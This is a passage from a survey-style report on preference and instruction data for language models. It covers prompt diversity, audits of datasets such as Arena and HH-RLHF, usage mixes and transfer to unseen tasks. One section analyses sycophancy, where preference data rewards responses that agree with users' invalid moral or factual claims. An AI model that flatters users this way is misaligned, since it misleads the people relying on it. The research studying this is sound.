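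| Prompts | Writers | Compression ratio | Repetition of long phrases | Similarity between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Robots | People | 2.47 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Dolly | People | 2.58 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| PersonaHub | Model | 2.84 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 instructions | Model | 3.20 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

The human sets also did better on the two remaining measures. However, these results mostly concern wording, and a set of prompts can cover many tasks in repetitive language. The people who wrote both human datasets also had a list of task types to help them.

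Models sometimes vary their wording more than people do. In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) used ChatGPT to repeat Larson and colleagues' collection of banking requests. ChatGPT used 29 percent more distinct words than the crowdworkers when no words were banned, and 11 percent more when some were. However, its sentences were longer, which gives more room for new words, and it produced more exact duplicates. In this study, the starting sentences already fixed what each request was about, so the model only had to reword it.

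For models, too, specific instructions seem to work better than general ones. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) studied shopping searches written by models. Giving the model a persona barely changed the variety of word pairs, but instructions about sentence structure clearly increased it. The effect varied by model, and Qwen3 became more repetitive.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

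*Banned words* have the best experimental support, but only for wording, and the results for trained models are mixed.

The argument for *changing the examples* is that fixed ones do harm. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each writer a different random sample from a growing pool of earlier items. They did not test this, but their students wrote more varied questions when shown no examples.

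*Caps per writer* are common sense, but there is little direct evidence that they help. *Quda* (2020), a set of questions about data, limited each person to 20 sentences to involve more people, but did not test this against having no cap. With a cap that low, a large dataset would need many more writers. CommonsenseQA, for example, would have needed at least 555 instead of 132.

Recruiting more writers helps little if a few still do most of the writing. Choosing which writers to collect more from may help more. *More Diverse Dialogue Datasets via Diversity-Informed Data Collection* (2020) used running statistics on the data to make that choice. The method produced more diverse conversations and better results on two tasks, recognizing emotions and generating dialogue.

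*Assigned topics* are the only one of these measures with evidence from preference data. In PRISM, the same people raised different subjects when the instructions asked for values or controversy. This shows that contractors will write about the subjects a developer asks for, but the developer still has to know which topics and tasks are missing.

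## What audits find in preference datasets, and how they compare with real use

To assign the topics that a dataset lacks, a developer needs to know what the dataset contains and what people ask for. Audits of finished datasets show which kinds of task they contain and which kinds of response people chose. Usage studies measure what people ask deployed assistants to do.

### An audit that starts without hypotheses

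Most audits test a list of guesses, such as whether people prefer longer responses. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds the patterns itself, in three steps:

1. *Find how the responses differ.* A model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
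2. *Name the features.* GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the responses apart, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't correlate with it.
3. *Relate the features to people's choices.* A regression estimates how much more or less often people choose a response with the feature, for a given difference in length.

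The first two steps use no human choices, so a developer can check which preferences a dataset could reveal before paying anyone to judge it.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, the preference data for Tülu 3, votes from Chatbot Arena, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and Reddit comments, where upvotes stand in for choices. On five of these datasets, the features achieved on average two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF they achieved only 30 percent, so much of what Anthropic's workers preferred remains undescribed.

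The researchers left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, so the audit can't show what people prefer in code. One line in their appendix describes the opposite filter, but this looks like a mistake, since the features they found mostly concern taste and opinion.

### Refusals in Arena and HH-RLHF

The table lists some of the features that Movva and colleagues found. The change in win rate compares pairs where one response has the feature with pairs where the other response has it.

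| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | How often the feature occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
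| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

A change of −31 points means that a refusal beats a response that doesn't refuse about 35 percent of the time and loses about 65 percent of the time, a difference of roughly 31 points. By the same calculation, a response in HH-RLHF that complies with a violent or illegal request beats a refusal about 43 percent of the time. Developers who combine the two datasets, as many do, give the model conflicting signals about requests it should refuse.

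This contrast probably comes more from the two groups' instructions than from their values. Arena's visitors bring their own requests and vote for the response they like. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, workers had to pick the more harmful response, and the published data mark the other response as preferred. Those labels show what workers thought was harmful, not necessarily what they would have liked to read.

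Movva and colleagues then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original Arena data chose the right response on 8.9 percent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models on which guessing would score 25 percent. Training on the changed data raised the score to 46.2 percent, with no clear loss on the test's other subjects.

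The researchers got this gain without changing any prompts. Arena already contained plenty of harmful requests, so a developer who responded to the poor safety score by collecting more of them from the same voters would probably have lowered the score further. The reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not use it to tune an assistant.

A second audit, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, seems at first to find a much weaker dislike of refusals. Its method starts from a list of traits. A language model marks which response in each pair shows more of a trait, and the researchers compare these marks with people's choices. Their measure, strength, runs from −1 to 1:

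$$\text{strength}=(2a-1)\times\text{relevance}$$

Among pairs where the two responses differ in the trait, *a* is the share in which people chose the response with more of it. Relevance is how common such pairs are. For refusals on Arena, the strength is only −0.05. But Movva and colleagues' figures imply nearly the same value, because −0.31 × 0.16 is also about −0.05. Voters dislike refusals strongly, but the two responses rarely differ in whether they refuse. Formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) influence Arena's votes more overall because responses differ in them so often.

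Findeis and colleagues also examined MultiPref, in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs. The strength for longer responses ranged from 0.30 to 0.38 across these judges, compared with 0.16 in Arena. For this trait, the dataset mattered more than the judge, although part of the gap may arise because MultiPref's responses differ in length more often than Arena's.

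### The same prompts with different responses

Movva and colleagues could not tell for certain whether PRISM and Community Alignment reveal different preferences because their responses differ or because their prompts differ.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues removes that uncertainty by using PRISM's opening prompts throughout and varying only the responses. In the first version of the data, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the responses independently of one another. The second version uses PRISM's original responses from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote four responses at once and was instructed to represent diverse values. GPT-4o then picked the response in each pair that was closer to a given value, such as tradition over secularism, and the researchers tuned Llama models on its choices.

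Models tuned on either of the first two versions hardly moved toward the chosen value. Their responses beat the untuned model's about half the time, no better than chance. Models tuned on the responses that Llama wrote together won around 70 to 90 percent of the time. The variety of PRISM's prompts helped little when all the responses to a prompt expressed similar values.

The same GPT-4o judge labelled the data and scored the results, and it made mistakes on 14 to 22 percent of a hand-labelled test set. These errors can't explain the difference between the versions, since they all had the same judge.

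Asking for responses with diverse values can introduce values that are irrelevant to the prompt, as happened with sustainability in Community Alignment. Annotators were much less likely to choose responses that emphasized sustainability, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and found responses that raised sustainability when users hadn't asked about it. One user wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the response suggested renting or buying second-hand. Annotators apparently objected to the irrelevance.

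A correlation like this can mislead a model as well as a researcher, because a reward model can learn a feature that isn't the reason for people's choices. It may learn to penalize talk of the environment, for example, even in answers to a question about climate policy. More prompts on which sustainability is relevant would help the model learn when people welcome the subject.

### When people prefer agreement

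Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Preference data could cause it if people choose responses that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made a claim. Assuming each sample contained the full 50,000, users made claims in 36 percent of examples from HH-RLHF, 26 percent from Arena and 22 percent from Community Alignment.

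A language model judged whether each claim was valid and how much each response agreed with the user. The table compares the preferred response with the alternative.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

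Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. This preference is mild, and some of it is harmless because a model should agree with users who are right. The gaps for particular kinds of claim are more informative.

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
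| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

Arena's voters preferred agreement most strongly in response to invalid claims about morals or relationships, where agreement does the most damage. Their preference was about twice as strong when the stakes for the user were high as when they were low. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much weaker when the stakes were high.

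The mix of valid and false claims in prompts can affect what a model learns, even if every individual choice is sensible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that people who make many valid claims will rightly prefer agreement, and a model trained on their choices may learn to agree in general. If few prompts contain false claims, the model sees few examples where disagreement is preferred. InstructGPT's difficulty with false premises may have had a similar cause.

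Differences in the datasets' mix of claims can't be the main reason for Community Alignment's small gap, because its gap is the smallest or most negative on every kind of claim for which the researchers give figures for all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its annotators were thinking more about values. The responses may also have contributed, since in 70 percent of comparisons they agreed with the user to the same extent. The researchers did not train models on the three datasets, so we can only guess how these gaps affect a model's behaviour.

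### Kinds of task in open datasets for DPO

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a language model to sort the prompts in open datasets for direct preference optimization (DPO) into 12 kinds of task. Information seeking was the most common in all four general datasets, making up 51 percent of HelpSteer, 49 percent of UltraFeedback, 38 percent of the Tülu 3 data and 37 percent of a mixture named ORPO. Mathematics came second overall, with 29 percent of ORPO and 17 percent of the Tülu 3 data. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2 to 6 percent.

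Giving a task a larger share of the dataset doesn't reliably make a model better at it. In tests by Djuhera and colleagues, models tuned on ORPO did better than models tuned on the Tülu 3 data on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, but worse on MATH, which has harder competition problems. The number and quality of the examples may matter more than their share.

The datasets' labels are also noisy. An independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs in the general datasets, though some of the disagreements are surely errors by the reward model.

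Editing looks badly underrepresented in the datasets. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a study by OpenAI, writing made up 28 percent of ChatGPT use. The study found that two-thirds of writing requests asked for changes to text that the user supplied. These figures imply that such requests made up about 19 percent of the total, compared with 2 to 6 percent for editing in the datasets. The true gap is smaller, because OpenAI's figure includes translations and summaries, some of which Djuhera and colleagues would have counted under information seeking. Still, the gap is consistent with how rarely prompts written for a dataset include people's own documents.

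### How far the mix of tasks is from ChatGPT's

These figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Language models sorted messages from about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts into 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. No one on the research team read the messages.

These topics and InstructGPT's ten kinds of task both fit into five broad groups, though they don't match each other directly. Generation, rewriting and summarization correspond to ChatGPT's "writing". Question answering and brainstorming correspond to "practical guidance" and "seeking information", which include tutoring and creative ideas. The table applies the same grouping to No Robots and Dolly. A dash means the dataset had no such category.

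| Group (% of prompts) | InstructGPT's customers | No Robots | Dolly | ChatGPT, July 2024 | ChatGPT, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 56.4 | 56.4 | 12.6 | 36 | 24 |
| Questions, advice and ideas | 26.2 | 26.2 | 63.1 | 43 | 53 |
| Code, mathematics and data | – | 3.5 | – | 12 | 5 |
| Images and other media | – | – | – | 2 | 7 |
| Chat, classification, extraction, other | 17.3 | 13.9 | 24.2 | 7 | 11 |
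| **Distance from ChatGPT, July 2025** | **39** | **35** | **23** | **19** | **0** |

The last row is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

where *p* and *q* are the two sets of shares. It is the smallest percentage of prompts that would have to move to another group to make the two mixes the same. For InstructGPT's customers, that is 39 percent, mostly because they asked for far more writing and far fewer answers and advice than ChatGPT's users did in 2025.

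The prompts from InstructGPT's customers, No Robots and Dolly each seem to differ from ChatGPT's mix by very roughly a third. Dolly seems closer to that mix than the real customers' prompts are, even though Databricks employees made up its tasks, but this depends on how the tasks are grouped. If classification and extraction count as questions about a text, the distances become 33 for InstructGPT's customers, 32 for No Robots and 34 for Dolly.

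Broad categories also hide differences. The table groups tutoring, which made up 10.2 percent of ChatGPT messages, with factual questions such as who built the Statue of Liberty. With finer categories, the distances could only stay the same or grow. InstructGPT's shares describe the prompts left after OpenAI's filtering, so they don't exactly match what its customers asked for.

The mix of tasks people bring to ChatGPT shifted by 19 points between July 2024 and July 2025. A dataset that matched it perfectly in July 2024 would have been 19 points off a year later, about half the gap for InstructGPT's customer prompts.

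The mix of tasks also differs between assistants. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations in chat and in Cowork, a product for delegating office work, by what they produced. About a third produced explanations, guidance or similar answers, about a third produced documents or other writing, and about a sixth produced code or other technical work. With a very rough matching of categories, this mix is about 24 points from that of InstructGPT's customers, closer than ChatGPT's is. A developer who wants a representative dataset therefore has to decide whose use it should represent.

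### Code, images and agents

Coding made up 35 percent of use on Claude's website by February 2026, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's data. InstructGPT's categories for customer prompts didn't include coding. The 35 percent figure is about twice the share of conversations that produced code or technical work in the June report, probably partly because explaining a bug counts as a coding task but doesn't produce a program.

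Technical help fell from 12 percent of ChatGPT messages to 5 percent in the year to July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues think people may have moved this work to coding tools outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also says that Codex, the company's coding agent, is probably drawing technical work away. OpenAI's statistics exclude Codex and business accounts, so they probably understate technical use, as its *Signals individual data* (2026) warns. Anthropic's March report (2026) describes a similar move among Claude's users, from coding in chat to more automated work through the API. A developer who took prompts only from chat logs would conclude that people were losing interest in code.

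People write less of a model's input when it works as an agent. In mid-2025 most people used Claude in conversation, but by June 2026 a growing share of sessions were long tasks that it carried out largely by itself. When people wrote a blog post with Claude in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds, but when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session had a single human prompt. After that prompt, an agent responds mostly to its own earlier work and the output of its tools.

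The audited preference data contain almost no long conversations. An agent can use 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, by opening one file, but when Movva and colleagues removed conversations longer than that from their seven datasets, they lost less than 1 percent of the data.

Newer logs would fill only some of these gaps, because people mostly ask for what they expect a model to do well. Requests for images and other media jumped in April 2025, after ChatGPT got better at generating images. They grew again after another image model came out in April 2026, reaching 7.8 percent of messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Earlier logs could have contained few of these requests, even if many people wanted images.

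The logs open to researchers and smaller developers also come from an unusual group of users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public collections of conversations as skewed toward casual use. Even a company with a billion users can't rely on its logs for tasks that models still do badly, and it may have to pay people to write them.

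## Experiments on transfer to kinds of task left out of training

Paying people to write tasks missing from the training data is worthwhile only if training on other tasks doesn't already teach a model to handle them. Researchers test this by leaving some kinds of task out of training and measuring how well the model does on them. The cleanest tests train models on demonstrations of tasks so simple that a program can write and grade them.

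### Rules the model has never seen

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small models to rewrite strings of letters. Each prompt contains a rule and a string, and the model has to replace the first occurrence of the rule's left side with its right side. Take the rule aa → bac and the string caaba:

1. The first "aa" is in second and third place, which splits the string into c, aa and ba.
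2. Replacing "aa" with "bac" gives c, bac and ba.
3. The correct output is cbacba.

If the string doesn't contain the left side, as with "canada" and this rule, the correct output is the unchanged string. Ordered lists of such rules can carry out any computation.

The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but started from random parameters, without any pretraining. The researchers trained each model on a million examples, varying how many different rules the examples contained, and then tested the models on rules left out of training.

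Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,300 examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with a handful of examples per rule. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules. When some of the rules did not apply to their strings, the threshold was again about 400. Below it, models copied every string unchanged, which is correct only when the rule doesn't apply.

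Real datasets contain far more of some tasks than of others, so Zhang and colleagues also varied how common each rule was. With 1,000 rules, a very uneven split made accuracy on new rules collapse. With 10,000, it made little difference. Their explanation is that rules making up less than 0.1 percent of the examples contribute little to learning, so a model trained on 1,000 uneven rules has too few useful ones to reach the threshold. That explanation is incomplete, because models learn well from 10,000 equally common rules, each only 0.01 percent of the examples. Still, having many more rules than needed clearly protects against an uneven mix.

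### Many rules of a few kinds

Training on many rules was not enough when the rules all looked alike. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used only rules with one of three patterns: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated sequences (abcabc) or mirrored sequences (abccbaabc). Models trained on one pattern could apply new rules of the same kind, but their accuracy on less regular rules was zero. Combining repeated letters with repeated sequences didn't help. Only models trained on all three patterns could apply less regular rules, and they needed far more than 500 rules to do so well.

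Varying the strings also helped. In another test, the left side of the rule occurred between one and 20 times in each string. With 500 training rules, models trained with the same number of occurrences in every string scored at most 7 percent, while a model trained with five different numbers of occurrences scored 62 percent. For developers, this suggests that it helps to vary both the instructions and the material people ask a model to work on.

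A pretrained model can already replace words, so the researchers gave Llama 2 7B the harder task of replacing a word and encrypting the replacement by shifting each letter along the alphabet. If the instruction is to replace "cat" with "dog" and shift by one, the model should write "eph" where "cat" was. Llama 2 also needed training on a wide range of instructions. When trained on only a few, it was correct only on sentences that it should have left unchanged.

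String rewriting lets researchers vary the number of tasks while keeping the amount of data fixed, which is hard to do with real requests. The experiments show that more examples of the same few tasks may never teach a model to follow a new instruction. But the threshold of 400 can't be used to estimate how many prompts an assistant needs. An assistant starts with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge their abstraction may leave out. Each string also has one correct output, whereas a request for a friendlier email has many good responses and people disagree about which is best.

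A new rule is still a request to rewrite a string, so it is more like another request for an email than a first request for code. The experiment with patterned rules comes closer to leaving out a kind of task, and transfer failed there until training covered several kinds.

### Mixing other tasks into coding data

The same researchers then studied real tasks in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024). They tuned two coding models, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeQwen, on 20,000 examples, replacing some of the coding examples with general ones from Alpaca. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and on stricter versions of both.

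| Coding examples | General examples | DeepSeek-Coder | CodeQwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Replacing a tenth of the coding examples with general ones improved coding by about three points, and replacing more helped less. The gain is small in practice. DeepSeek-Coder solved ten more of HumanEval's 164 problems but did no better on the ordinary version of MBPP. The two models' scores for the mix with 4,000 general examples are identical on all four benchmarks, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

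*Only-IF* (2024), a later version of the work, reports that a model trained on the best mixture of 20,000 examples scored 67.1, while one trained on 75,000 coding examples scored 66.4. The small gap and a difference in training method weaken this comparison. The researchers updated all of the model's parameters in the larger runs but used a lighter method in the smaller ones.

*Only-IF* also includes a more informative experiment, in which Mistral 7B was trained mainly on mathematics, code and logic problems. One of the tests was IFEval, which has over 500 prompts with explicit instructions that a program can check.

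| Training data | Score on following instructions | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 reasoning problems | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 reasoning problems and 10,000 general examples | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 80,000 reasoning problems | 24.7 | 51.6 |

Training on four times as many reasoning problems improved scores on the other tests but not on instruction following. Replacing half of the original problems with general examples raised the instruction-following score by almost 19 points. The paper attributes this gain to diversity, but coverage explains it at least as well, because the general examples included a kind of request that the reasoning data lacked.

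### Shifting the prompts or the responses

Leaving a kind of task out of preference data can also make the reward model less accurate. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two changes that can affect accuracy. Under *prompt shift*, the test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. Under *response shift*, the prompts come from the same distribution but the responses do not, for example because a newer model wrote them.

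In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained on English summaries of English posts. They translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and measured how each change affected the model's accuracy and calibration error. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the summary people preferred, so guessing would give 50 percent. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

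| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Prompt shift lowered accuracy by two points and response shift by more than six. Translation changes the language but not the task, so the smaller drop from prompt shift doesn't show that a developer can safely rely on a narrow set of prompts. The researchers also replaced, inserted and deleted words at random. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. The reward model's scores apparently depended largely on the summary and little on the post. Such a model loses little accuracy when the prompts change, but it will also apply the standards it learned for summaries to requests that call for something else.

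Unfamiliar prompts are also hard to detect from a reward model's scores. LeVine and colleagues tried a standard detection method on the translated data, using a measure on which guessing gets 50 and perfect detection gets 100. The method got 73 for translated summaries but only 63 for translated posts.

Lin and colleagues made larger changes by training reward models on one preference dataset and testing them on five others. They compared two ways of getting a score. An *explicit* reward model is the separate network used in RLHF. An *implicit* one comes free with DPO, because the tuned policy defines a score:

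$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A response scores highly if tuning made it much more probable than it was under the frozen copy. The table shows accuracy for Gemma 2B, the smallest of the three models tested.

| Training data | Explicit, same dataset | Explicit, other datasets | Implicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 75.3% | 62.2% | 74.6% | 59.2% |
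| HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 64.1% | 70.8% | 59.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 77.5% | 65.6% | 74.8% | 62.0% |

Explicit reward models lost between 7 and 13 points on other datasets, and implicit ones between 11 and 15. The change in prompts can't account for all of these losses, because the responses and the judges changed too. For example, the explicit model trained on Arena agreed with HH-RLHF's labels only 54 percent of the time. Arena's voters dislike refusals and HH-RLHF's labels often favour them, so even a perfect model of Arena's voters would disagree with many of those labels.

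To isolate prompt shift, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles that the same people had judged. The explicit reward model again did better than the implicit one. The researchers also used each kind of reward model to label a policy's responses to new prompts, then trained the policy on those labels. After two rounds, the policy's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate had risen from 10.1 percent to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1 percent with the implicit one.

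### From Python to US history

The widest test of this kind, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), uses 69 pairs of training and test data. In some pairs, the training and test tasks are very different. A reward model built on LLaMA 30B trained on at most 650 comparisons of responses to Python problems, then picked the better answer to US history questions 84 percent of the time (a table caption in the paper gives 90 percent). Training on ordinary Python also carried over to a version of the language with altered rules.

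To test whether the reward model had learned to judge if a response follows the instruction, Clymer and colleagues designed other pairs, using prompts on which following the instruction and some similar habit lead to different choices. One prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that the responder would get $100 for using them. A response in capitals breaks the instruction, but reward models often preferred responses of this kind.

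The next table shows some of the results. The last column gives the accuracy of a reward model trained on the same kind of task as the test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | With training on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Python | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Mathematics | Instructions with a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
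| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Prompts that tempt a model to repeat a user's mistake | 94% | 97% |

The last column shows that LLaMA could distinguish good responses from bad ones once it had examples, so lack of ability was not the main cause. Training on other tasks did not make it use that ability. In ordinary Python data, the response that follows the instruction is also the correct and helpful one, so a reward model that favours correct answers and one that favours following instructions would make the same choices throughout training. Their choices would differ only when somebody asks for a wrong answer.

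Clymer and colleagues compared tuned reward models with a baseline that picked whichever response the untuned model assigned a higher probability. The reward models agreed with this baseline on 70 percent of test examples but were right on only 66 percent. This hints that their choices depended slightly more on how likely a response sounded than on whether it followed instructions. The researchers tested whether reward models learn to use probability as a shortcut during training and found little support for this explanation. They suggest instead that features common in pretraining text are easier for a reward model to learn.

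Changing the training method did not solve the problem. The best of seven methods scored near or below chance on six of the 15 hardest pairs. Larger models did better on pairs of very different tasks, but on average they did no better on pairs designed to expose wrong habits. The exact scores are dated because the models were from 2023, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and ChatGPT wrote much of the test data.

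However, replacing just six of 650 training examples, about 1 percent, with examples from the test's kind of task reversed the failure on most of the pairs the researchers tried. An exception was a reward model that had learned to prefer short responses, which kept that preference even when a tenth of its examples favoured long ones. A developer who knows which kind of task is missing could feasibly replace 1 percent of the training examples.

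### Explicit and implicit reward models after 2024

Newer work complicates the finding that explicit reward models transfer better. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The "changed wording" tests kept the same kind of task but changed the responses, mainly by rewording or translating them.

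| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed wording (another set of problems) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General requests and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

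Razin and colleagues trace implicit reward models' weakness with new wording to how they compute scores. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, in which "Sure" and "Yes" are close together. An implicit model's score depends on the probabilities of particular words. In a simplified setting with one-word responses, the researchers prove that training an implicit model to prefer "Yes" to "No" leaves "Sure" and "Never" tied, because training changes both probabilities by the same factor. With longer responses, implicit models that had learned to prefer agreement to disagreement did worse than chance once the responses were reworded, choosing correctly only 2 percent of the time, while explicit models made no mistakes.

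On mathematics and code, the implicit models trained on UltraFeedback scored ten points higher than the explicit ones, and the theory does not explain why. This conflicts with an earlier result from Lin and colleagues, who trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark that Razin and colleagues also used for mathematics and code. In that test, the explicit model scored 83 percent and the implicit model 72 percent. A developer can't count on either type to do better on a kind of task left out of training.

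After training only on mathematics, both types of model did no better than guessing on general requests and code, whereas training on UltraFeedback carried over to mathematics to some extent. This fits the idea that varied prompts help, but it is not a clean test because UltraFeedback's prompts come from many sources and some probably involve mathematics or code. The mathematics data may also have taught a shortcut based on the problems' wording, since an implicit model scored 97 percent on one set of problems and 52 percent on another.

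### One request, four audiences

A reward model can fail on a familiar task if it misses what a particular prompt asks for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests for this. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same basic request, written in different styles, and each response has a prompt for which it is the best choice. In an item about the meaning of armed robbery, a short, formal response suits a prompt for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

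This design exposes a reward model that ignores prompts. Such a model would rank the four responses in the same order every time, so its top-ranked response would be right for exactly one prompt in four. In comparisons of two responses, the model would be right exactly half the time.

The best of 24 reward models picked the right response from four options 49.3 percent of the time, and the best in pairwise comparisons was right 70 percent of the time. Current reward models therefore use the prompt, but not reliably. Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The most accurate model in pairwise comparisons gave the same ranking for all three wordings 58 percent of the time. A much larger language model that ranked all four responses at once was about as accurate, but gave the same ranking only 16 percent of the time.

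An explicit reward model also beat a DPO-tuned policy on *RMGAP*, by 62.7 percent to 55.4 percent in pairwise comparisons. Both were 8-billion-parameter models from the Tülu 3 project. *RMGAP* does not withhold any task, so its scores reflect sensitivity to the prompt more than transfer. Models generated its prompts and responses, and it tests preferences about style.

### Tülu 2 and languages other than English

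Reward-model accuracy is only indirect evidence about the policy that people use. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports direct evidence from Tülu 2, a set of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were first tuned on demonstrations and then trained with DPO on preference data that were mostly in English. The DPO stage improved their open-ended responses but lowered their scores on TyDi QA, a test of question answering in several languages. The researchers suggest that the scores fell because the data contained too little text in other languages.

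InstructGPT also trained almost entirely on English prompts, and it seemed to become better at following instructions in French. The two results measure changes from different starting points. InstructGPT started from GPT-3, which often failed to treat a prompt as a request, so it had much to gain in every language, whereas Tülu 2 already followed instructions before DPO and had less to gain and more to lose. InstructGPT also got worse at translating French, but mixing pretraining text into its training recovered most of that loss. Tülu 2's DPO stage did not mix in pretraining text.

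Part of Tülu 2's drop in score on TyDi QA may come from the form of its answers. The benchmark compares each response with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned from English preferences to write fuller responses can lose points even when its response contains the right answer. Retraining with the same number of preference pairs, some of them in other languages, would show how much of the drop comes from the missing languages.

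## Experiments with preference data: more prompts or more responses?

A developer with a fixed budget can pay for preference pairs on new prompts, such as requests in languages missing from its data, or for more responses to prompts it already has. For Llama 2, Meta chose more prompts with only two responses each, and did not test the alternative. Later experiments compared the two, and their results seem at first to conflict.

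### Fewer prompts with more responses

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, kept the total number of responses fixed and varied the number of prompts. They started from HH-RLHF, where each prompt has two responses, and had two language models, Curie and Alpaca, write more. With 48,000 responses in total, they could use 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three or 12,000 with four.

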